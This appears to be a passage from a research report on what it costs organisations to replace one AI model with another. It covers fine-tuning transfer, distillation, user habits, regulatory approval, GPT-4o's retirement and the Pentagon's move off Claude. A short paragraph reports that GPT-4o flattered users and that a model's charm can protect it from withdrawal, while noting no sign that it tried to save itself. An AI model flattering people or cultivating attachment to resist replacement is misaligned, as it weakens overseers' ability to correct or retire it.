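The transfer clearly worked, but in mathematics it produced a model about as good as the old one. Most of Llama 3.1's improvement in mathematics came with its own fine-tuning, which the transfer did not include.

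Transferring fine-tuning also works only between closely related models. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with five versions of the open model OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training. The last version scored 65.5% on school mathematics before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning the previous version raised the score to 77.1%, slightly more than direct fine-tuning did. Adding those from the earliest version instead lowered the score to 19.6%.

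Xu and colleagues get better results by adjusting how much of the old fine-tuning and how much of the model's update to add. In one test of sorting messages by topic, adding both at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy, while a better mixture gave 77.2%. They then train the model briefly on the original task, which made services ready up to 8.9 times faster than other methods. Such techniques can greatly reduce the work of updating a family of open models. But they don't help a customer who wants to switch from one provider's hosted model to another's, because that customer has neither model's weights.

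### Training the candidate on the incumbent's answers

Fine-tuning the candidate on the incumbent's answers, a form of distillation, avoids the problem of mismatched weights. The two models can have different structures, and the method doesn't require the original labelled examples. Chen and colleagues tested this on three upgrades to models with different structures or vocabularies. They ran the old personal model on stored film descriptions and trained the new one to match its predictions. The new model's accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below the old model's to 1.9 points above it, and was at most 1.7 points below what training on people's real tags achieved.

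The new model learned from the probability that the old one gave to every tag, so a log of answers would not have been enough. When Chen and colleagues used only the old model's top choice, which is closer to what a log contains, accuracy was 1.8 to 3.3 points lower. An organisation that wants the probabilities has to collect them before the old model is retired, if the provider makes them available.

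The method also preserves mistakes. In one upgrade, the new model got wrong 14% of the answers the old one had got right, compared with 21% after training on real tags, but training on real tags corrected more of the old model's errors. The method is therefore a poor choice for an organisation that is switching to get better answers, though it suits one that wants nothing to change.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *ErrOPD* whether faults pass from one model to another. They trained "teacher" models to end a list one item early about a fifth of the time, an error that the "student" models almost never made beforehand. Students trained on the teachers' written answers then made the error about as often as the teachers. In a second method, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each word. This passed on almost none of the error in a short training run, but when training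 lasted five times as long, the student made the error at the teacher's rate in three of eight runs with Qwen3. The second method also requires the incumbent model to be available as the teacher during training.

*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student model can outperform a model trained on the original data because the teacher's answers smooth out random errors in that data, but the student also copies the teacher's systematic errors. Distillation's wider effects are harder to predict. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model gave stereotyped responses to 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard models, but they leaked less private information in several tests.

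An organisation can have people correct known faults in the log before training on it. It should also have the candidate answer each test question several times, because Li, Jiang and colleagues found that testing only the most likely answer missed the inherited error in Qwen3. Faults nobody has noticed will pass to the candidate, and a shadow trial that scores it by agreement with the incumbent will count them as correct.

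## How users, staff and approval rules tie an organisation to one model

After engineers have moved an application to a new model, the people who use it still have to adjust. They have learned how to phrase requests to the old model, when to trust its answers and which mistakes to look for, and some have grown fond of it. In regulated work, the new model may also need approval before anyone relies on it.

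### Learning how to ask

People now leave more for chatbots to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from spelling out the requested action to letting the model infer it. Such prompts depend on how a particular model fills the gaps, as Tursio found when GPT-4.1 left out a sorting step that nobody had asked for.

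People seem to start experimenting again when they switch to a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on a public chat service. Their phrasing had settled by their last GPT-3.5 sessions, but after the switch it varied about as much as a beginner's. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which draws partly on the same service's logs, found that people change their behaviour comparatively little over time. It looked at things like conversation length and type of task, so both findings can be true, since people may reword their requests for a new model but use it for the same jobs.

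Logs can't show how much the rewording helps. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this in a randomised experiment with 1,893 people. Each person used either OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its more capable successor, DALL-E 3, and had at least ten attempts to recreate a given picture. Software scored how similar each result was to the original. The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, which let them split the improvement into two parts:

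gain from the model = (old prompts on new model) − (old prompts on old model)

gain from prompting = (new prompts on new model) − (old prompts on new model)

The model contributed 0.0084 points of similarity and prompting 0.0079, so about half of the benefit came from how users wrote their prompts. People using DALL-E 3 wrote 24% longer prompts, but those prompts did not clearly improve results on DALL-E 2.

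The even split is less certain than it looks, because the gain from prompting had a p-value of 0.024, which implies that the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.015. The total improvement was also modest, at 0.19 standard deviations.

Still, the result suggests that shadow deployment is biased. In a shadow trial, the candidate model receives requests that people wrote for the incumbent, so the trial measures the gain from the model itself but not the gain from people adapting their prompts to it. An A/B test can measure both if it lasts long enough for people to adjust.

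Adjusting may not take long. The median participant finished in 22 minutes, without training. But no participant switched from one model to the other, so the experiment doesn't show how long old habits last. Jahani and colleagues warn of "behavioral lock-in", though they did not test for it, in which people who have fitted their prompts closely to one version adapt less easily to the next.

Using software to rewrite prompts did not spare people the effort. In a third group, GPT-4 silently rewrote users' prompts for DALL-E 3, which removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. This was in December 2023, and GPT-4 was used to improve prompts in general, not to match a particular picture. A newer model given the user's goal would probably do better.

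The paper also gives a reason to expect this tie to weaken. In its mathematical model, the best quality a user can reach is

1 − k / (θ × s)

where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill at prompting and k is the cost of effort. Doubling θ halves the gap in quality between a skilled user and an unskilled one. The experiment agreed with the direction of this prediction, since weaker users gained more from the upgrade. If the pattern holds for other kinds of model, skill at prompting will matter less as models improve, and an organisation will lose less of value when it switches.

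### Learning when to trust the answers

People who work with a model also learn where it fails, and a better model can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Checking the box instead always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and workers could learn the pattern in its errors, such as failing on every blue square.

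After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Workers did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced new ones, they did worse than they would have without the update, though their results stabilised as they learned the new pattern.

The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per box at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, so the update adds only 0.2 cents per box. If the update moved all of Marvin's errors to boxes on which the worker had learned to trust it, average earnings would drop from 3.2 cents to 0.2 until the worker noticed. If a mistake cost 4 cents instead of 16, they would drop only to 2 cents. The harm from a switch depends heavily on the penalty for an unnoticed error.

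Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates:

C = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

C is 1,540 / 1,600, or 96%, in the earlier example of a bank's shadow trial, and about 71% for the two Qwen models that Sheng and Lu compared on MMLU-Pro. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, on predicting deaths in hospital, it was only 40%, although the new model was clearly better overall. They had trained the old model on just 200 examples, so today's users would probably see a much higher figure. *MUSCLE* later found that language models tend to introduce more new errors when the overall improvement is small. Replacing a model with a slightly better one may therefore disrupt users more than replacing it with a much better one.

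Later work casts doubt on how much people learn about a model's errors. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did tasks with an AI, found out each time whether it was right, and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of the 7,200 trials, the estimate did not change. Some people may have changed their minds by too little to report, and bigger surprises did change estimates more often.

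People also trust a model before they have used it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on the model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. They learned to rely on it less only when shown the right answers. In final trials without that feedback, the advice changed participants' minds 89% of the time when they had been unsure and 44% when they had been confident.

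In most offices, staff don't learn the right answer after each request, so they probably know less about their model's errors than Bansal's players did and would lose less of that knowledge in a switch. Too much trust in the new model is a greater danger than distrust, which is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites evidence that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse. In medicine, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns, patients could come to harm before users have adjusted. An organisation that has run a shadow trial can reduce this risk with little effort, because it already has a list of the requests that the candidate gets wrong and can show it to staff before the switch.

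### How users kept GPT-4o for six more months

Attachment to a model can delay its replacement even when few people feel it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users |
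| Within days | Restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users, after protests |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT |

When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, a news report, puts that at roughly 800,000 people, which assumes 800 million users. Most ChatGPT users don't pay and couldn't choose GPT-4o, so the share must have been higher among those who could.

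OpenAI explained that some paying users had needed time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In response, it adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth, enthusiasm and tone. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, so anyone who had settled on that model had to switch again. Large organisations get more time to adapt their work. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets them keep some older models for a limited time.

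Users protested against the loss of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% mentioned dependence on the model for work and 27% an emotional bond. One person wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business", while others mourned a friend. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%). This suggests that a company could reduce resistance by letting people switch when they are ready, though posts can't prove what caused the anger.

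Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. These figures describe committed protesters, who posted about ten times each on average, not ChatGPT users in general.

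It's hard to tell how much the protesters lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares several GPT generations, disputes in its title that they had lost empathy. Even a replacement that scores as well on empathy as the old model can feel unfamiliar to someone who talked to the old one every day.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported, in the week of the retirement, that some users were trying to recreate the model. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o through its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. But on 17 February it withdrew the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, according to Wu. The newest fixed version left dated from November 2024, so even people with the skill to build a replacement could not get back quite the model they knew.

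### What stored memories tie down

Many chatbots keep notes about each user, such as their job, current projects and preferred style of answer, and add relevant notes to later prompts. The app stores these notes as text, separately from the model's weights, so a provider can change the model and keep the notes. A customer who moves to another provider may have to start again, so the notes tie users to a provider more than to a model.

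Providers have begun to make switching easier, at least for customers arriving from competitors. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives people a prompt for requesting everything their old chatbot has stored about them, word for word where possible. They paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate notes they can review. People can export their memories from Claude the same way. Anthropic calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

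Google's Gemini can import more. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced a similar copy-and-paste tool in March 2026, along with a way to upload a complete chat history as a file. At launch, neither was available to business accounts or to people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Google has since brought the import tool to the UK, according to *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Anthropic's tool does cover business accounts on its Team and Enterprise plans.

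In the copy-and-paste method, the old chatbot writes the list and may leave things out. Anthropic's prompt includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but a model that left out an item could easily confirm an incomplete list. Transferring the full chat history avoids that problem, but the new model then has to find what matters in years of conversation.

Neither method transfers the old model's manner, which mattered more to the GPT-4o protesters than personalised help or a shared history of work. Only 11% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned either of those. The protesters were also staying with the same company, so better export tools would not have solved their problem.

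### Approval in banks

A bank can't always switch models as soon as its engineers and staff are ready. If it uses a model to help decide who gets a loan, specialists usually have to validate the model, which means checking that it works as intended and finding its limits.

Banks also have a long-standing form of shadow deployment, in which a challenger model scores the same applications as the approved model, often called the champion. The bank compares both sets of scores with what borrowers later do. But if the champion rejects an applicant whom the challenger would have accepted, the bank doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid. It therefore learns most about applicants whom both models would accept.

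On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their main guidance on such models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting what the model does. Models from outside suppliers need validation too, even when the supplier keeps the code and training data secret.

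The guidance recommends comparing a model's predictions with real outcomes and mentions "benchmarking to other models" as one way to check that a model is sound, but it doesn't require a challenger model. It uses "effective challenge" to mean criticism by independent experts, not comparison with a challenger.

A footnote in the guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the models that this kind of replacement usually involves, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves each bank to decide which controls those models need. The guidance isn't binding either. Regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative ones, so the gap in coverage may close.

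For now, how much work it takes to approve a new language model depends largely on the bank's own policy. A cautious bank may still apply its full validation process. If that takes three months and the provider retires the model a year after its release, the bank gets at most nine months of use from it and has to validate a successor in that time to avoid an interruption.

### Approval in medicine

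The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, such as software that reads scans. A significant change to a device can require a new application, which discourages manufacturers from improving their models. Manufacturers can now get some changes approved in advance through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 (Ropes & Gray, 2024) and issued a newer version in August 2025.

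According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should set out:

- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, test and introduce them
- what effect they could have on the device's safety and performance

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make each listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

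This makes a foreseen change much easier, but a manufacturer can only describe what it can foresee. A plan probably suits retraining the same model on new scans better than replacing it with another company's model that doesn't exist yet. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* followed an AI system for breast scans in routine use. The system had to go through full accuracy tests again when the developer changed the model's architecture, but not when the developer only corrected coding errors. A complete replacement would also need the full tests.

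Approval rules make a switch slower and more expensive, but they also require much of what a good trial needs. To get its first model approved, a bank or manufacturer has to choose test cases, set acceptable limits and record outcomes, and it can reuse most of that work for the next candidate. Few of the developers in Kim's study of model retirements mentioned any tests, so a regulated organisation may find a switch expensive to approve but know far better than those developers did whether it is worthwhile.

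### Which ties resemble a chief executive's entrenchment

Taylor attributed most of the apparent cost of dismissing a chief executive to entrenchment. Whether an AI model is entrenched also depends on who benefits from keeping it.

Staff knowledge of a model's quirks is valuable to the organisation, but that value is limited and fairly easy to estimate. If 500 employees each lose three hours to relearning, at $50 an hour, the lost time costs $75,000. A new model that saves $25,000 a month recovers that in three months. The old model is entrenched if the organisation expects to use the new one for a year but still refuses to switch because managers dread the complaints.

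Attachment to a model is harder to judge. In a companion app, a familiar personality is part of what customers pay for, so they lose something of value if the company removes it. In a call centre, staff may like a model's manner even though it gives customers worse answers. A blind comparison would help to reveal this.

GPT-4o also resembles a chief executive who keeps the job by charming the board. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to GPT-4o, in April 2025, because it flattered people too much. Training a model to please people can protect it from replacement, though nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to save itself.

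Stored memories are valuable to the user, but the difficulty of moving them mainly benefits the provider. Good export tools let users switch providers without losing those memories.

Approval rules protect borrowers and patients, who don't own the organisation or decide whether it switches models, so the cost of following the rules is real even when the owners would rather not pay it. But people who don't want to reopen a decision can also use the rules as an excuse. A risk committee that insists on full validation for a model that drafts internal emails does little to protect borrowers, and it can't claim that regulators require the validation, because the federal guidance doesn't cover generative AI.

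## What replacing models has cost in practice

Prompts, habits and approval rules make a model harder to replace, but only records of real replacements can show how much harder. Most of the useful records date from 2026. They cover open-source projects whose models shut down, companies that swapped the model in a working application, consumers who pay for chatbots, and the US Defense Department, which had to remove Anthropic's Claude from its classified systems.

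Some of these users moved to the same provider's next version, while others left the provider. Users who upgrade usually keep the same account, contract and request format. Leaving can mean replacing all three, and in a secure institution it can also require new approvals. Frequent upgrades therefore don't show that leaving a provider would be easy.

### Open-source projects whose models shut down

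Kim searched GitHub, a website where developers share code, for commits (saved changes to a project's files, each with a short description) that mentioned retired models by name alongside words such as "migrate" and "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026, and Kim matched 5,139 of them to a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 3,933 of these, the model had already shut down, so Kim could check whether the developer had acted in time.

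Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations. Many of the rest just updated a list of model names. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after. When Kim corrected for them, the share of migrations that came after the shutdown rose from 72% to 82%. The median change came 39 days after the model stopped working.

Although about four out of five migrations were late, only about a third of all migrations were late repairs to a working product. The two readers classed 40% of the late migrations as such repairs, 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, and 14% as tidying up. Many of the projects were probably inactive, since 45% of the late changes came more than three months after the shutdown, and few people would leave an application they relied on broken for that long. Popular projects were just as late as obscure ones,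 but Kim measured popularity by GitHub stars, which show that people like a project, not that anyone uses it.

Developers migrated on time more often when they had longer notice. Anthropic's models mostly had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations came after the shutdown. OpenAI's Assistants API had a year's notice, and only 13% of migrations were late. Kim's estimate implies that doubling the notice period multiplies the odds of a late migration by about 0.39. At that rate, if 80% of migrations were late with 60 days' notice, about 61% would be late with 120 days and 38% with 240.

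The estimate is based on only 13 retirements, and some of them don't fit the pattern. OpenAI gave 183 days' notice before retiring an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, yet 97% of the matched commits were late. Developers may also have planned ahead for the end of the Assistants API because it required them to rewrite code.

The size of the change depended on the type of application:

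| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents and tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

The fine-tuned figure comes from only 62 commits, in which developers had to replace the tuned model as well as its name. Among the migrations that the readers confirmed as real, the median was 7 lines for prompt-only applications and between 224 and 411 for the other three types. Complex applications therefore do seem to need much larger changes than simple ones, but the exact figures for them look unreliable.

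Lines of code are also a rough measure of work. A developer may add unrelated features in the same commit, or spend a week testing a change of one line. Projects that already had a gateway added a median of 20 lines, compared with 8 for projects without one, probably because developers of simple projects don't install gateways rather than because gateways cause extra work. Projects with gateways were about as late to switch models as the rest, so being able to switch easily did not make developers switch sooner.

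Few developers left their provider. Of the 2,236 commits that named the new model, 8% moved to a different provider, while 16% added a second provider and kept the first. Most of the others moved to the retired model's designated successor, much as a board promotes the executive it has already chosen. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than other developers. Verint's move from Claude to Qwen was therefore unusual.

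Developers who had been through a model retirement before were usually still late. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements, and 73% were late both the first time and later. The median delay fell from 45 days the first time to 22 the second.

Kim's data don't show why so many developers stayed. Some may have found the successor good enough, and others may have wanted to restore service with the least effort. The data also leave out developers who changed models without naming the old one in the commit, and those who abandoned their projects.

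### Companies that swapped a working model

Businesses report that replacing a model takes far more work. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past year while keeping the application around it.

Among those respondents, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

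The new model did as well as the old one or better in 55% of cases. In the other 45%, either performance fell and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the original model. A company that reworked its application may have ended up with a better product, while one that went back had paid for a migration and gained only what it learned. Because the 45% includes both outcomes, it is an upper limit on the share of swaps that companies reversed.

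These percentages are less precise than they look. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports that the June round of the same survey had 101 self-selected respondents. If the October round was about the same size, only 47 or so people described a swap, and sampling error alone means the true figure for "a few weeks or more" could be anywhere from 57% to 83%. People who have just been through a painful migration may also be keener to answer questions about it, and nobody can calculate how much error this self-selection adds.

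"A few weeks" could also mean one engineer working in spare time or a team working full time. VentureBeat did not ask which parts companies had to rework or why they had switched. Its question covered any change of model, so upgrading from one Claude model to the next counted the same as moving from Claude to Gemini.

The survey found weeks of work, while Kim's study found a median of six new lines of code for the most common type of application. Testing may explain some of the difference, because a company might spend a month testing before it changes six lines, and few of the developers in Kim's data mentioned any tests. Companies of this size also tend to have more complex applications and more to lose from a bad answer.

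A few weeks of upgrade work is easier to justify for a company that uses the model heavily. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 at 20% below the price of the version it replaced. Suppose that upgrading takes two engineers four weeks, at $4,000 a week each, or $32,000. An application that spends $20,000 a month on the old version would save $4,000 a month and take eight months to recover the cost, by which time a newer model would probably be available. An application that spends $200,000 a month would recover it in less than a month.

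The owner of the smaller application could reasonably skip the upgrade unless the new model also gave better answers. Sudhanshu Bist, who heads platform infrastructure engineering at the freelance marketplace Upwork, told VentureBeat that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model". But PayPal has changed the model in an application "many times", according to Ren Zhang.

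### Consumers who pay for chatbots

A person who pays for a chatbot usually has no software to rebuild and can cancel in a few minutes. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used US card payments from January 2021 to April 2026 to study how often these customers leave. Depending on the provider, only 20% to 45% were still paying a year later. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

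OpenAI kept the largest share of its paying customers. IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, says 77% of them were still paying one month after their first payment and about 45% after a year, compared with nearly 70% after a year for Netflix and Spotify. The report's lowest figure is 25%, for Google, which doesn't match the 20% in the paper's own summary, so its breakdown by provider should be read with some caution.

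Egan and colleagues take the low retention as a sign of low switching costs. They also found that people switched more around the release of major new models, and that fewer people paid for several services at once as the services became more capable. In the statistical model they fitted to the data, consumers care much more about having an AI service than about which company provides it.

Taylor saw that boards rarely dismiss chief executives and inferred that dismissal is costly. Egan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the opposite observation, inferring from how often customers leave that leaving costs little. Both inferences depend on how much people would gain by switching. Some customers may also leave a chatbot because they no longer need one, which is little evidence of what it costs to move to another.

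A cancelled subscription is also not always a replacement. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the records leave out free accounts and those that employers pay for. Someone who stops paying for ChatGPT may have moved to Claude, gone back to the free version of ChatGPT, or started using an account at work.

A customer who stays with a provider doesn't necessarily keep the same model. Someone who kept paying for ChatGPT while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 would count as retained. Retention therefore measures loyalty to a provider. It doesn't capture attachment to a particular model, like that of the people who protested over GPT-4o, unless they cancel.

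Paying for two chatbots lets a person run something like a parallel trial. YipitData, a data company that tracks email receipts, followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. Around 92% were still paying for Claude, so about two-thirds must still have been paying for both. They may have kept both because they used them for different jobs.

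YipitData also found that 80.4% of people who had paid only for ChatGPT in December were still active customers six months later. At that rate, about 65% would remain after a year, well above the 45% for OpenAI in the card data. The most likely reason is that YipitData's group included long-standing subscribers, while the 45% figure covers only people who had just started paying. New customers often try a service and leave. Those who stay past the first few months seem much less likely to leave, as one would expect if habits and stored memories build up over time.

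Businesses leave software suppliers much less often. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) cites a survey in which the typical company selling online software to businesses kept 91% of its existing customers' revenue from one year to the next. This is only a loose comparison, because the figure covers all kinds of software and measures revenue rather than customers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that companies will drop an AI provider as readily as consumers do.

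### The Defense Department's move away from Claude

The largest documented change of provider began with a political dispute over whether the US Defense Department could use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on limits covering mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and the military had six months to phase them out.

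Claude had been the first AI model approved to run on the military's classified networks, and by then staff were using it to analyse information and write code. Air Force Times (2026) reported that it was also built into Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. Maven relied on prompts and workflows that engineers had made with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model.

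Predictions of how long the Pentagon would take to replace Claude varied widely. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it was "simple to swap out the models". But any successor needed security approval. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Two weeks into the phase-out, the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

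The US Defense Department took about seven months to replace Anthropic's Claude. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting, says that the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. The department has since confirmed that it has stopped using Claude.

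The department therefore missed its deadline by about a month but finished much sooner than Saunders had expected. Other organisations may not switch as quickly. The order came from the president, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting. An ordinary agency that wanted to switch to a slightly better provider would not get the same priority.

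Some staff resisted the change. Air Force Times quoted a Pentagon technologist who said that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Waiting made some sense while the dispute was in court, even if it looks like entrenchment, because an agency that finished early might have had to pay for the move twice if the ban had been lifted. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting only on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

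The switch also disrupted work. An official told Air Force Times that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Excel. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. Bansal and colleagues demonstrated the same danger in their game with defective boxes, where the stakes were far lower.

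It is harder to tell whether the military now has better or worse models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the systems, which did not allow staff to build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the comparison is better evidence about the harness than about the models.

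Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what it cost in dollars to replace Claude. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million and Palantir's Maven-related contracts more than $1 billion, but these sums measure the work the contractors stood to do, not the cost of the replacement.

This case still shows one advantage of software. Claude could keep working while its successors took over one system at a time, even though the government had decided to get rid of it. A company that has publicly called its chief executive a security risk can't usually keep that person in the job for another seven months. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the department now uses several. Once a second provider is approved and connected to the department's systems, switching to it later should cost much less.

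### Which costs these records capture

Each of these records covers a different part of replacement cost:

| Record | Who switched | Type of switch | Costs it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Open-source developers | Mostly a new version from the same provider | Rebuilding, in lines of code |
| Marshall | Companies with at least 100 employees | Either | Engineering time, probably for evaluation and rebuilding together, and some disruption |
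| Egan and colleagues | Consumers | Leaving a provider | No direct costs, only how often people leave |
| Defense Department reports | One very large institution | Change of provider | Total time, with examples of rebuilding, disruption and resistance |

None of them measures the search for candidates or separates evaluation from the other work. This is a serious gap because the main supposed advantage of AI models over chief executives is that they are easier to evaluate. Better trials would greatly help a company that spent five weeks of a six-week swap on testing, but would do little for one that spent those five weeks rewriting prompts.

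The records suggest that the work grows roughly with the size of the change. Moving a simple application to the next version can take a few lines of code, a business application often takes weeks, and changing provider across the military's classified systems took seven months. But these cases differ in the application as well as the type of switch, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the extra work comes from leaving the provider. The Defense Department might have needed several months even if it had only been approving a new Claude model.

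The consumer figures are the least useful guide to what organisations will do. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude gives up some habits and perhaps some stored memories, whereas Palantir had to rebuild software that people were using in a war.

### Swaps that nobody tried

People are more likely to replace a model when it is cheap to do so, so an average based only on completed swaps tends to understate the cost of switching. Suppose that ten companies would each gain slightly more than 5 from a better model, and that switching would cost them 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Only the five companies with the lowest costs switch, and their average cost is 3. The average for all ten is 5.5, but a survey of completed swaps leaves out the five companies that are locked in.

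VentureBeat's figures on effort have this problem because they cover only the 47% of respondents whose companies had swapped models. Some of the others may have decided against a swap because of the work involved. But not every untried swap would take a lot of work, since some companies already have a model that does a simple job well.

Card records similarly don't show whether a subscriber stays with ChatGPT because it is the best service or would prefer Claude but doesn't want to lose three years of conversations.

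Forced replacements are more informative in this respect because they include people who would never have chosen to switch, which makes Kim's data and the Defense Department's experience especially valuable. But a developer who abandoned a project because migration was too much trouble would probably not appear in Kim's data, so the hardest cases may be missing there too. Deadlines can also make switching harder, because people can't wait for a quiet month or a better replacement.

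Taylor estimated the cost of chief executive dismissals that never happened. Doing the same for model replacements that were never made would require cases in which an organisation tested a new model, found it better and kept the old one anyway. Companies that run shadow trials could provide such cases by recording what they decided after each trial and why.

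## Whether replacement stays cheap when one AI system runs the organisation

Most of the models in these records did one job among many, such as answering customers or searching documents. A model that chose suppliers, set prices, hired staff and decided what the organisation should do next would be much closer to a chief executive. The best-documented cases are small businesses that researchers set up as experiments, including a café in Stockholm that has replaced its AI manager once.

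### From 100,000 tickets to four decisions

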